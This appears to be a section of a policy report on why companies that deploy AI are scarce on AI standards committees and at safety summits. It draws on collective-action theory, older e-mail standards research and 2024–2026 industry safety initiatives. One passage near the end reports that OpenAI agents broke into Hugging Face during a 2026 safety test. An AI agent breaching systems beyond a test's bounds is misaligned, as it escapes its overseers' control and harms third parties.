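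India is an exception to the general secrecy. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* gives names and employers. Its entries for the group on foundational standards include an academic from the Indian Institute of Technology in Patna, two people from the non-profit Wadhwani AI and one person acting in a personal capacity. Some entries carry remarks such as "No further response". Another Bureau document lists employees of Intel and Infosys who volunteered for a project but sent no further update. These notes fit the national officer's remark that few members do the work, and suggest that a published membership list for JTC 21 would also overstate participation.

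Banks and hospitals may be better represented in SC 42's joint groups for particular industries. One group is examining what standards financial services need for AI. Another covers healthcare, and its planned projects include one on how healthcare organisations should identify and treat bias in AI, according to ETUC. Deployers have a reason to join because the work is about their own use of AI, but the groups' membership doesn't seem to be public, so their presence is a guess.

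Consumer groups and unions find SC 42 harder to follow than JTC 21. The organisations with a guaranteed role in European standards have no automatic right to take part in ISO and IEC committees, and attending both SC 42 and JTC 21 would double the work. No contributor to ETUC's newsletter could attend SC 42's October 2025 meeting in Sydney in person, so they reported on it from the documents. After a Canadian proposal to make it easier to take part, SC 42 surveyed its national members in 2025 about how they recruit and keep new experts.

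### The claim that business has too many seats

Forrester complained that businesses that use AI are missing, while Corporate Europe Observatory complains that business is already overrepresented and that consumers, workers and others affected by AI systems are missing.

Corporate Europe Observatory's argument begins with what the standards have to decide. The AI Act requires the remaining risk from a high-risk system to be "acceptable", including the risk to fundamental rights, and leaves much of the detail to standards. Engineers can measure how much more often a hiring system rejects women than men, but how large a difference to tolerate is a political question that a software company's engineer has no special authority to answer. Earlier harmonised standards covered matters such as the flammability of toys. The researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, whom the organisation cites,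 observed that the AI Act is the first law to use such standards to show compliance with fundamental rights.

The people with the most at stake also have the least capacity to take part. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels. One non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents, and Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said that gathering members' feedback while attending meetings was a full-time job. EU law gives four organisations, representing consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups, a right to take part. The EU helps fund them, but they have no vote. Slides from a trade union presentation at a January 2026 event of CEN and CENELEC (2026) described ETUC's formal right to give an opinion as having "limited teeth". To influence the votes, a union would need an expert in each of the 34 national bodies, and ETUC doesn't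 have them. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, also asked for stronger participation by small firms, unions and civil society.

This argument is strong, but in one respect it undermines the call for more deployers on standards committees. Corporate Europe Observatory points to the thousands of people in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Australia who were falsely accused of benefit fraud because of biased algorithms. Public authorities deployed those algorithms. Adding those authorities to a standards committee would not have given the claimants a seat, and the two groups' interests were directly opposed once the accusations had gone out.

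People affected by an AI system often can't see patterns in its decisions. A farm worker who is refused a loan knows about one refusal, while the bank's files might show that the system marks down farm workers in general. Applicants have more reason than the bank to want that evidence used. The loan officers who override the system's scores may be union members, so an ETUC expert could bring some of a deployer's knowledge to a working group without its commercial interests, as long as bank staff tell their union what they see.

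Both complaints about the committee can be accurate, since large technology companies can have many seats while banks and borrowers have few, but their remedies conflict. Adding ten experts from banks and hospital companies would raise the business share of the LinkedIn sample from 55% to 58%. Corporate Europe Observatory would presumably object to that increase, while Forrester would welcome the added experts.

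### The Commission's defence

The European Commission answered that civil society is already well represented for product safety work. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all the working groups, and ETUC leads the inclusiveness task group. Other active participants include 5Rights, which works on children's rights online, and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. The environmental organisation ECOS mostly monitors the work. Civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a difference in the working groups, though one who had recently left the consumer organisation BEUC wanted to see the votes before judging the effect.

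The Commission also argues that private companies are the main users of harmonised standards, but this supports seats for developers more than for deployers. The "users" of a standard are the organisations that follow it to obtain the presumption of conformity, and for the AI Act these are mainly providers of high-risk systems. The argument therefore justifies a seat for Philips, for the software firm that sells the loan-screening system and for a bank that builds its own. A bank that only buys the system uses AI but is hardly a user of the standard in this sense.

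Deployers without a committee seat can still comment on draft European standards. Before adopting a standard, the national bodies hold a public enquiry open to anyone from a member country. The enquiry on the quality management standard ran until 22 January 2026. A bank could have used it to object to a particular clause, but by then the working group had agreed on the structure and most of the text.

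### The European Ombudsman's decision

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, have consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It based these requests on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

The Commission replied that the rules for expert groups wouldn't work for standards, because members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Requiring this of JTC 21 members would shut out every company that provides AI systems, and the committee would lose their technical knowledge. That is a reasonable objection to copying the rules in full, but it doesn't apply to publishing who people work for. The Commission argued that it didn't hold that information, and that drafts and minutes aren't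 part of EU law. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards, but the Commission said the ruling did not extend to documents from the drafting process.

In a letter dated 30 April 2026, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work and what it had done to make the work inclusive. But she noted that the Court had not ruled on access to minutes and lists of participants, and she asked for a meeting on whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

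In her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration, according to the summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it meaningfully reviews their standards before approving them. She also noted its work to increase civil society's participation. Still, she encouraged it to use its existing means to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures, and suggested several ways to do so.

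The Ombudsman investigates EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so her finding concerns only how the Commission supervised them. It leaves open whether large technology companies have too many seats on JTC 21, as the complaint alleged. Publishing every expert's employer would make it possible to count the banks and hospitals on the committee, but the count would be incomplete unless consultants also named their clients.

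## Why companies that use AI stay away

Few banks and hospitals take part in JTC 21, although no rule excludes them and any company can apply to join its national standards body. Summit hosts, by contrast, choose their guests. The most likely causes of companies' absence are the small stake each has in any one rule, the cost of taking part, a lack of specialist knowledge, invitation lists and secrecy. Some companies may also have good reasons to leave the work to others.

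### Olson's argument and an invented example

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, argues that people with a common interest will not necessarily organise to pursue it. A better rule benefits everyone it covers, including those who did nothing to obtain it. Each of them therefore has a reason to let the others contribute, which economists call free riding. Olson argued that unless a group is small, or someone compels or rewards its members, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests". The political scientist Elinor Ostrom quotes this passage and notes that the argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". The name overstates the argument, because Olson thought collective action could succeed if its organisers gave people an incentive to contribute, according to Econlib, an online economics library.

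Suppose a standards committee is considering a clause that lets a developer skip some tests of its model. The clause would save the developer €10 million over the life of the standard. Each of 1,000 deployers would have to spend €20,000 running those tests itself. Drafting takes a year, and a seat on the committee costs €100,000 a year.

The developer will attend, because it expects to gain more than it spends even if its presence raises the clause's chance of adoption by just over one percentage point. A deployer would lose €80,000 by attending even if it were certain to defeat the clause, because it would spend €100,000 to save €20,000. No deployer attends, the clause passes, and the deployers together lose €20 million, twice what the developer saves.

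Five deployers splitting the cost of a seat would break even, and if all 1,000 split it, each would pay €100. But any of the five would be better off paying nothing, like the other 995. Deployers sharing a seat would also have to find each other and agree on what their representative should say.

This result depends on the numbers assumed. A large bank that stood to lose €500,000 would attend alone if it thought its chance of defeating the clause was better than one in five, and the other 999 deployers would benefit for free. A seat also gives a deployer a say on every clause in the standard. With ten such clauses, an ordinary deployer would stand to lose €200,000 and might think the seat worth buying. If the clause cost each deployer only €5,000, they would still stay away, but their total loss of €5 million would be less than the developer's saving. Their absence therefore doesn't prove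 that a rule is bad.

The theory fits some of what happens in practice. Werle (2000), in *Institutional aspects of standardization*, observes that producers usually develop standards because they have the most to gain from them. The Frontier Model Forum also fits, since its four founders were a small group with a great deal at stake. The theory is less convincing for the largest banks, whose stake in AI standards may well exceed the cost of participating.

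### What companies said about e-mail standards

Research on e-mail in the 1990s allows a rough test. Standards bodies regularly called for more users on their committees, but *User Participation in Standards Setting* (Jakobs, Procter and Williams, 1998) disputed that this would help. There, "users" means organisations that use information technology in their own work, which is close to "deployers" here. Jakobs's doctoral thesis, *User Participation in Standardisation Processes*, gives the fullest account of what seems to be the paper's survey.

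Jakobs approached 353 people, mostly senior or long-standing participants in committees at four organisations. Sixty-nine answered, most of them in 1995. He also questioned large international companies that used e-mail and interviewed 13 company representatives in and around London.

| Organisation | People approached | Suppliers | Commercial users | Government users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | 176 | 146 | 3 | 10 |
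| ISO | 58 | 31 | 2 | 9 |
| ANSI, the American standards institute | 61 | 33 | 15 | 9 |
| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | 58 | 32 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 353 | 242 | 21 | 34 |

The others were consultants, academics and researchers. The 21 commercial users made up 6% of the total, but 15 of them sat on the ANSI group, which settled American strategy and didn't draft standards. On the other committees they were 6 of 292, or 2%. Because Jakobs mostly chose senior or regular participants, the table could leave out companies that attended only occasionally.

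Most of the companies that used e-mail took no part in standards work. They told Jakobs that they saw no real benefit or were too busy, and he took both answers to mean that it wasn't worth the effort. Only one company worked on general infrastructure standards because it had identified needs of its own. It was very large, and its representative said that suppliers' "finished" products usually needed two more years of joint work before they could handle its network. By joining the committees, which other companies of its size didn't do, it could tell several suppliers what it needed before they had designed anything.

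Two fairly small companies did take part in work on electronic data interchange, which lets companies' computers exchange documents such as orders and invoices. They had to exchange data with a great many partners, and no company in their sectors was powerful enough to set the format. Their participation supports Olson's emphasis on how much each member has at stake, but not his expectation that members of large groups will wait for others to act, since both companies acted on behalf of their market segments.

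E-mail may have been too unimportant to companies in 1995 to justify the effort of joining standards committees. Jakobs, Procter and Williams (1997), in *Competitive advantage through participation in standards setting?*, found that almost all the European companies in their study discouraged staff from sending business information by e-mail. American companies relied on it more and seemed more active on committees, so the researchers cautiously suggested that European companies might follow in three to five years.

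Later work gives little sign that this happened. Voß, Procter and colleagues (2003), in *End-User Participation in Standards Making?*, still found that few user organisations took part in standards work, and in 2006 Jakobs described users and small firms as "hardly represented at all". Neither counted e-mail committees again, so their findings are not a strict test of the prediction. But companies depended on e-mail far more by then, so growing dependence on AI may not by itself bring deployers to the committees.

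### Whether more users would help

Committee members disagreed about whether more users should take part. In the survey by Jakobs, 46% were in favour without reservation, 33% were opposed, and 21% were in favour under certain conditions, for example if users only reviewed requirements. Only four of the 69 respondents worked for commercial users, so most of the support came from people who did not. Supporters hoped that users' real requirements would make standards more widely accepted. Opponents expected slower meetings and long wish lists. One pointed out that the US government had pressed companies to develop a family of networking standards and then failed to buy the products.

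The 1998 paper by Jakobs and colleagues objects that more users on a committee means more company delegates, not necessarily more people who speak for users. In the ANSI group, for example, half of the 14 respondents worked for commercial or government users, but only four described themselves as advocates for users. The other ten saw themselves as representing their employers. A bank's expert on JTC 21 would probably also argue for what suits the bank, which may be of little use to a hospital.

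Dominique Foray had come closer to the official view in *Users, standards, and the economics of coalitions and committees* (1994), where he argued that excluding users from work on information technology standards reduces the standards' benefit to society. But he also thought that users needed effective coalitions to take part, and that each new interest gave a committee another aim to accommodate. He therefore disagreed with Jakobs and his colleagues less than it seems, since none of them expected much from users who take part individually.

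### Money and time

Committee members mostly blamed money for the absence of users. The fee for joining a national standards body is probably the smallest part of the cost, and Corporate Europe Observatory doesn't consider it a significant barrier for a multinational. Staff time matters more. An ISO committee member told Jakobs that nobody can be effective part-time. Members of ISO, ITU and ANSI committees said that speaking for or against a proposal at meetings influenced technical decisions more than anything else. They also wanted companies to send the same person each time, because newcomers tended to reopen settled questions.

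Companies can end up paying to take part for years. Work on X.400, the main official e-mail standard of the period, began in the second half of the 1970s, and the first version came out in 1984. The European Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023, and the first one reached the Official Journal more than three years later. A bank that joined at the start to influence the whole set would still be paying to take part.

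Reading the finished standards also costs money. Marion Ho-Dac, a law professor who volunteers on the French AI standards committee, points out in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the Official Journal doesn't print harmonised standards in full. Most standards bodies sell the texts, although the 2024 court ruling on public access may change that. The price is trivial for a bank, but a small firm may resent paying to learn what its software supplier has agreed to do.

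Cost is probably not the whole explanation. The companies in the e-mail study could afford air fares, and they complained that they would get too little in return. The IETF, which writes technical standards for the internet, had no formal membership, and anybody could read its drafts and join its e-mail discussions. Still, only one of the 58 regular participants whom Jakobs approached was a commercial user. He selected people who went to its meetings, so he would have missed any company that followed the work by e-mail alone. Even so, free entry was clearly not enough to bring many users to the meetings. Lower costs would probably make more difference to a regional hospital than to an international bank.

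### Specialist knowledge

Many committee members thought that users lacked the technical knowledge to contribute. Jakobs doubted that this was true of large companies, because they often had to design their own workarounds for poor standards and products.

Voß and colleagues saw the same thing at a factory that built diesel engines to order. One series alone came in 19 basic types and at least 3,500 customer configurations. Standard business software couldn't control the assembly lines in real time, so the factory used a custom system that connected equipment from many suppliers. One robot could communicate only over an older kind of network. Its supplier asked an enormous price to change that, so the staff installed a gateway between the two networks instead.

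People who do such work know a lot about how standards fail in practice, but much of what they know applies to only one site. The contractor that wrote the factory's control system hoped to reuse parts of it elsewhere but could reuse none of it. Voß and colleagues concluded that user organisations were unlikely to join committees directly, and proposed that they pass on their experience while solving their own problems. A single factory is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, though it shows why a committee might struggle to use what a deployer tells it.

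Jakobs and colleagues also argued that companies can't state useful requirements for a new service before they have any experience of it. This is a fair excuse for AI agents, which most companies have only recently begun to use, but a poor one for loan screening, because banks have used statistical credit scores for decades and know how loan officers respond to them.

Banks may lack the ability to turn that knowledge into a testable requirement, and may be unfamiliar with committee procedure. One expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that some participants had been doing standards work for twenty years and "know the code by heart". But a bank can hire a consultant with these skills, so its lack of expertise mostly adds to the cost of taking part. It is a more serious obstacle for organisations that can't afford consultants.

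### Invitations and secrecy

These reasons don't explain why companies that use AI were absent from the summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul, which a bank could not attend without an invitation. Seven companies that use AI did accept places on the AI for Good Global Commission. But serving on a commission of public figures takes far less of a company's time than drafting a standard, so their acceptance doesn't mean they would also join JTC 21.

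The standards committees keep both their members' names and their working drafts private. In the invented example, every deployer knew that the clause would cost it €20,000. In practice, a company outside the committee may not see a clause until the public enquiry, so it would have to pay for a seat before knowing whether it needed one.

JTC 21 has become a little more open. In the autumn of 2024 its chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, published an overview of several dozen work items, a step he called "highly unusual" for a standards committee. A bank can learn from an entry on risk management or bias that a standard is coming, but not what it will cost. Secrecy is unlikely to be the main reason deployers stay away, since few commercial users took part in the IETF, where drafts were public throughout. But secrecy probably makes companies that already expect little benefit even less inclined to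 join.

### Leaving it to suppliers

Many companies in the e-mail study relied on their suppliers to speak for them. One representative told Jakobs, "if you like, they're proxies for us". This was often sensible, because Jakobs and colleagues found in their 1997 paper that most of the faults companies complained about came from products that implemented the standards badly, and a supplier could fix those much faster than a committee could. Likewise, a bank whose loan-screening system has a confusing settings page should call the firm that supplied it.

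But suppliers don't pass on everything they hear. Jakobs described them as a filter between users and committees. A supplier might solve a customer's problem by adding something to its own product, and the committee would never learn about the problem. The addition could also make the product incompatible with others and tie the customer to that supplier. One supplier in the study said many of its customers expected it to take part in standards work, but none of the others mentioned such pressure.

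How well suppliers represent deployers probably depends on who would bear the cost of a rule. The software firm that sells the loan-screening system needs information from the model developer as much as the bank does, so it has good reason to ask for a clause requiring model developers to disclose more. It has much less reason to support a clause about what software firms must disclose to banks.

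Another defence of staying away is that customers can refuse to buy bad products. In the invented example, deployers that understood the clause would each pay €20,000 less for the model. The developer would lose €20 million in revenue to save €10 million, so it would do the tests after all. This defence holds only if deployers notice the missing tests and can turn to another supplier. Jakobs objected that a poor standard limits even products that follow it fully. His objection is weaker when the fault is a missing duty, because a large bank can still demand the tests in its contract, though a small firm that accepts a supplier's usual terms can't.

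### Trade associations

A trade association can pay for the €100,000 seat by collecting €100 from each of 1,000 members. Companies could still benefit without joining, so associations usually also offer things that only members get, such as training, legal advice and conferences. They then use members' fees to pay for committee work. Olson thought that large groups needed such incentives.

The companies that Jakobs questioned favoured working through the American and European e-mail associations more often than any other route. But one user association, the International Telecommunications User Group, had nobody in the technical groups he studied, although it had long represented users at the ITU. Some committees gave user associations a formal link, which let them attend meetings and receive documents but not vote.

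ISO and the ITU also set up groups for users' requirements but later closed them. According to one ISO committee member, nobody could agree on who counted as a user, the technical groups saw the new group as an obstacle, and the money to send real users ran out.

It can also be hard to tell whom an association represents. One person asked Jakobs how anyone could stop suppliers from influencing user groups or setting up their own. ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, listed 27 full members as users, but Jakobs judged that only about half of them were really users. The others included one that ran a global network and an energy company that hoped to become a large telecoms operator.

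The same difficulty arises with AI, because many associations have both developers and deployers as members. Corporate Europe Observatory found at least two people on JTC 21 who also worked for DIGITALEUROPE, a technology lobby group in Brussels. It isn't obvious that such a group can speak for any deployers among its members.

Suppose that the developer and all 1,000 deployers in the invented example belong to one association, whose working group decides its position on the clause. If joining the working group costs €5,000 in staff time, it is worthwhile for a deployer that sees a better than one-in-four chance of changing the association's position. Joining is a much better prospect than paying €100,000 for a committee seat. But the developer still has 500 times as much at stake as any one deployer, and can send more people with more time to prepare. If it also pays a large part of the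 association's budget, the association's staff may prefer to take no position.

An association with mixed membership can therefore speak for deployers when developers want the same thing, such as clearer rules or more time to comply. It represents deployers poorly on how to divide duties between developers and their customers. A bankers' or hospitals' association has less of this conflict, although some of its members will build their own AI systems. An association of all deployers would face the problem Foray described, because banks, hospitals and manufacturers want different things from a standard.

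### Sector regulators

A bank may also stay away because banking rules matter more to it than summit declarations. Its supervisor can inspect its loan models and penalise it, while a declaration has no legal force. If the bank has only one specialist in AI policy, it makes sense for that person to answer the supervisor's consultation rather than attend the summit.

The AI Act may give banks less reason to join AI safety and governance forums. Under Article 26, a bank meets its duty to monitor a high-risk AI system by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. Banks can also discuss AI with each other in financial-sector bodies.

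This explains absence from summits better than absence from JTC 21. A bank's supervisor can require the bank to understand its loan scores, but it has far less power over the software firm, and less still over the model developer. JTC 21's standards will influence what the software firm tells the bank, so a bank that deals only with its supervisor gives up some say over information it needs. Deployers in less regulated industries give up more. A staffing company that screens job applicants with AI also uses a high-risk system but usually has no close equivalent of a banking supervisor to consult.

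## How attendance shapes what safety meetings discuss and agree

The guest list for one meeting can influence the agendas of later ones. The host picks a theme and invites people who know about it. Those guests bring papers and make pledges, and the next host builds part of the agenda around these papers and pledges. If AI summits work this way, one narrow guest list could keep deployers' concerns off the agenda for years. The first two summits followed this pattern fairly closely, but later hosts departed from it.

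### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

The British government chose the most capable AI models as the theme of the Bletchley Park summit, then invited the companies that build them. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU called on developers to submit these models for safety testing. The Seoul summit six months later followed the same invitation list, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, although Seoul's published list has fewer than half as many companies. At the leaders' session, a few companies presented the safety measures they had taken in line with the declaration. The theme of the first summit made developers the natural speakers at the second, because an airline or a hospital group would have had little to present.

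Attending the Bletchley and Seoul summits probably mattered less than being consulted beforehand. The British government published the Bletchley Declaration on the day the summit opened, so a bank could not have changed the text by attending. The main company pledge in Seoul also came out on the first day. Guest lists are still useful evidence of who was consulted, because hosts presumably consult many of the organisations they invite.

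### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

That pledge was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024. The 16 original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four more companies, including Nvidia, joined later. None of the signatories is clearly a deploying company. The Seoul guest list included two borderline cases, Amazon and SK Telecom, and only Amazon signed.

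The commitments apply to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Signatories promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training. They would set thresholds above which a severe risk is intolerable and explain how they would stay below them. If nothing could bring a model's risk below the threshold, they would not develop or deploy it. They would publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They would also report publicly on how they were keeping the commitments, leaving out dangerous or commercially sensitive details, and share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

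A bank that builds a tool on a signatory's model benefits somewhat, because it can read the signatory's framework to learn when the developer might hold back a new version. The signatories also endorsed good practices that include reporting a model's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. But the commitments are voluntary, and the bank isn't a party to them. They also concern severe risks, such as a model that helps someone make a weapon, so a framework is unlikely to cover how the model treats farm workers' seasonal income.

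Developers' promises can still affect companies that had no part in them. AI Safety Connect's *Shared Responsibility*, which announced a side event at the New Delhi summit, argued that how the largest AI firms approach risk and testing increasingly defines trusted adoption in practice. A bank's auditors may come to treat a published safety framework as proof that a model is safe to use, although nobody wrote it for that purpose.

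The deadline for the commitments was the Paris summit of February 2025, but they weren't the main subject there. France called its event the AI Action Summit, and French officials told CSIS beforehand that safety would be one of five topics.

### The 2026 proposal for common standards

In June 2026 the heads of AI companies proposed common standards for advanced models at the G7 leaders' lunch in Évian. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested creating them through an international forum, possibly led by the United States, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). His colleague Chris Lehane said afterwards that standards might help countries keep access to these models, a pressing concern because the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models five days earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for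 a US-led AI coalition* reported that the lunch produced no binding commitments. But the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto records that leaders at the summit agreed on sharing data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessment methods.

Three of the executives want different kinds of body to set the standards, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that can block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded body under federal supervision, modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokers. Altman wants a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. All three would regulate only the few models powerful enough to cause catastrophic or strategic harm.

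By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body of their own, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order stalled. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes this to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The founders haven't settled the authority's membership rules. Some people in the industry fear that it will shut out rivals, especially open-source developers, but the dispute doesn't involve deployers.

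On 29 September, Amodei, Altman's deputy Greg Brockman, Zuckerberg, Huang and the heads of Google and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. They promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). On 3 December, the chairs of Trump's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for the accord's four main goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies have until the end of December to hire their auditors.

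### Replies to the proposal

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argued in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) that the G7 should take up the companies' idea for AI standards, but that governments and civil society should help write the standards and governments should enforce them. He cites as a precedent the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering and which can blacklist countries that don't comply. He also wants the standards to go beyond technical matters and govern how AI companies treat those who depend on them, for example whether they give application developers fair access to models and computing power.

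Wheeler mentions enterprises among those whose interests need protection but doesn't ask for seats for them. His term "industry" could include banks and manufacturers, but the only companies he discusses are developers. Critics of self-regulation commonly leave out companies that use AI in this way. They usually want more room for governments and the public, and seem to assume that business is already present.

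Other replies came from within the technology industry. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares five developers' policy statements and finds that Meta rejects any review before release, arguing that the United States could lose its lead through even a month's delay.

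In November, FedEx, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, General Motors and three other companies that use AI launched America's AI Deployer Council, complaining that corporate America had been "left out of the conversation" (Mills, 2026, *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*).

### Five concerns of deployers

A deployer at these meetings would probably raise five matters: documentation, notice before a model changes or is withdrawn, liability, testing where the model is used, and incident reports. The council's adviser, John Bailey, has publicly raised incident reports and sudden shutdowns. The other three are inferences from a deployer's position in the supply chain. The table compares all five with the Seoul commitments and the reported terms of two American initiatives from 2026, the White House accord and the planned standards authority.

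| Concern | Seoul commitments, 2024 | American initiatives, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Public reports on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Auditors' reports, which go to the developer's board |
| Notice before a model changes | Nothing | Nothing reported |
| Liability | Nothing | Nothing reported |
| Testing in the place of use | Developers' risk assessments should consider the context of deployment | Standards for tests before release |
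| Incident reports | General promise to share information, with more detail for governments | Standards for reporting incidents, with no reported duty to tell customers |

If deployers had attended, the rules on incident reports are the ones they would most likely have changed. Bailey told Mills that AI companies have to report incidents to regulators but don't have to tell the businesses that use the models, even though those businesses are "still mitigating the risk on the other side". A clause requiring AI companies to send their customers a copy of each report would fix this. Developers might reasonably object that a warning about an unrepaired flaw, if sent to thousands of customers, will also reach attackers. A committee that included both developers and deployers could agree to delay the customers' copy or shorten it.

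Better attendance would have done less to get customers advance notice. When the US government ordered the suspension in June, Anthropic shut the two models down worldwide without warning, according to the G7 Research Group. A government that fears for national security is unlikely to wait because a summit text promises customers thirty days' notice. But most changes to models are ordinary upgrades, which a developer could easily announce in advance. The G7 leaders discussed access to models at Évian, but as a problem for countries rather than for hospitals or airlines.

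*G7 France*, a briefing book for the summit, did address liability. It said that who is responsible when an agent causes harm (the developer, deployer or operator) is deeply contested. The leaders might have avoided the subject even if deployers had been at the lunch, because liability is mostly a matter of national law, and developers and deployers want opposite answers.

Developers sometimes raise concerns that a deployer, such as a power company, would have raised. For example, Pielemeier and colleagues note that Microsoft proposed "safety brakes" in a 2023 policy paper, which would let the operators of critical infrastructure disengage a misbehaving AI system.

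### Evidence from the United Nations and from research

The consultations for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance are the clearest evidence that different groups want different agendas. According to Tanner and colleagues, only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills and infrastructure for AI. Most other groups put safety first. A meeting of governments alone would therefore probably have had a different main topic from a meeting of everyone else.

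The rankings can't show what deployers would change, because the groups are too broad. If the private sector ranked safety first, that could reflect submissions from developers, deployers or both. One company could also use "safety" to mean preventing a catastrophe, and another to mean avoiding faulty loan decisions. The organisers didn't have to choose between the two priorities, because their agenda had separate sessions on the gap between countries with and without AI, on safe and trustworthy AI, and on two other themes.

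A similar imbalance exists in research. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 226 tools for responsible AI, such as checklists, audit methods and software. Of the 82 tools whose creators reported testing whether they were usable or effective, 78.0% addressed the work of developers and 18.3% that of organisational leaders. Only 23.2% covered putting a model into use, and 26.8% covered monitoring it afterwards.

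The researchers name deployers as another neglected group but give the figure for them only in a chart. They use the word differently from the AI Act, to mean testers, auditors and the people who fit a model into existing systems. A bank's loan officers would count as end-users, whom 11.0% of the tools addressed, and its executives would count as leaders. The shares of tools addressing those two groups are a better guide to how much help a bank can expect.

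Summit hosts didn't decide which tools researchers would write, so guest lists can't be the main cause of this imbalance. Kuehnert and colleagues suspect that people tend to see developers as the main actors in AI. Summit hosts may share that view. If they do, it explains both the guest lists and the agendas, and inviting a few banks would only partly correct it.

### The case for meetings centred on developers

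It makes sense to hold some meetings without deployers, because the gravest risks can arise before any customer has used a model. Someone could steal the model from its developer, or it could get out of control during a test. 李 recounts that during a safety test in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No bank or hospital could have prevented that, but OpenAI could have by changing the models or isolating the test properly.

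Only a developer can retrain a model, delay its release or decide not to build it. A company that only buys AI could not meaningfully make the most important promise in the Seoul commitments, which is to abandon a model whose risks are intolerable. Inviting only developers also keeps the group small, which can help it agree faster. A host with one day to persuade twenty executives to accept limits on dangerous models would use that time poorly by discussing software contracts.

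This argument justifies inviting developers, but not letting them write the rules alone. Axios points out that the largest companies already have the lawyers and technical staff to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups would struggle. It adds that critics fear rules that entrench the leading companies. Independent researchers and governments can guard against that when the rules concern model testing, probably better than a bank can.

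### Failures that appear only in use

The argument for developer-centred meetings is much weaker for failures that no test before release would reveal. Kuehnert and colleagues cite a study of a child abuse hotline whose staff used an algorithm to help decide which calls to refer for investigation. Workers made different decisions from the same algorithmic output, and senior workers were more likely to refer a case. A developer could have checked the algorithm's scores for fairness and found nothing wrong, even though families were treated unequally depending on which worker took the call.

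Deployers hold most of the data from real-world deployment of AI. At a July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, experts on AI governance generally agreed that they needed more of this data, though they also saw obstacles to collecting it.

Developers and governments need little help from deployers to deal with model theft, dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons, or loss of control in training or testing. But they need deployers to help them understand what happens when staff rely too heavily on a system or apply it inconsistently, when products interfere with each other, and when work stops because a model is withdrawn. Dealing with cyberattacks requires both groups, since a developer can restrict what its model will do for an attacker, but a power company has to repair its own systems. Managing agents also requires both, because the developer trains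 the agent and the deployer decides what it may access.

The planned standards authority would deal with both tests before release and incident reports. Leaving deployers out of the work on tests would do little harm, but excluding them from the work on incident reports would be a mistake, because they often have to limit the damage from an incident.

### Whether the guests set the agenda

For the most part, the agenda seems to determine who attends. The Bletchley summit had a theme before it had a guest list. Seoul kept much the same guest list but added innovation and inclusivity to the programme. Later hosts moved further from safety, first to "action" in Paris and then to "impact" in New Delhi. Alanoca and Okolo see both of these later summits as a turn towards innovation and the promotion of national AI companies. That turn would suit the host governments at least as well as their guests.

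Organizers have also invited deployers when the subject required them. In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Attackers had already made the problem urgent, so the providers didn't have to win a place first and then put it on the agenda.

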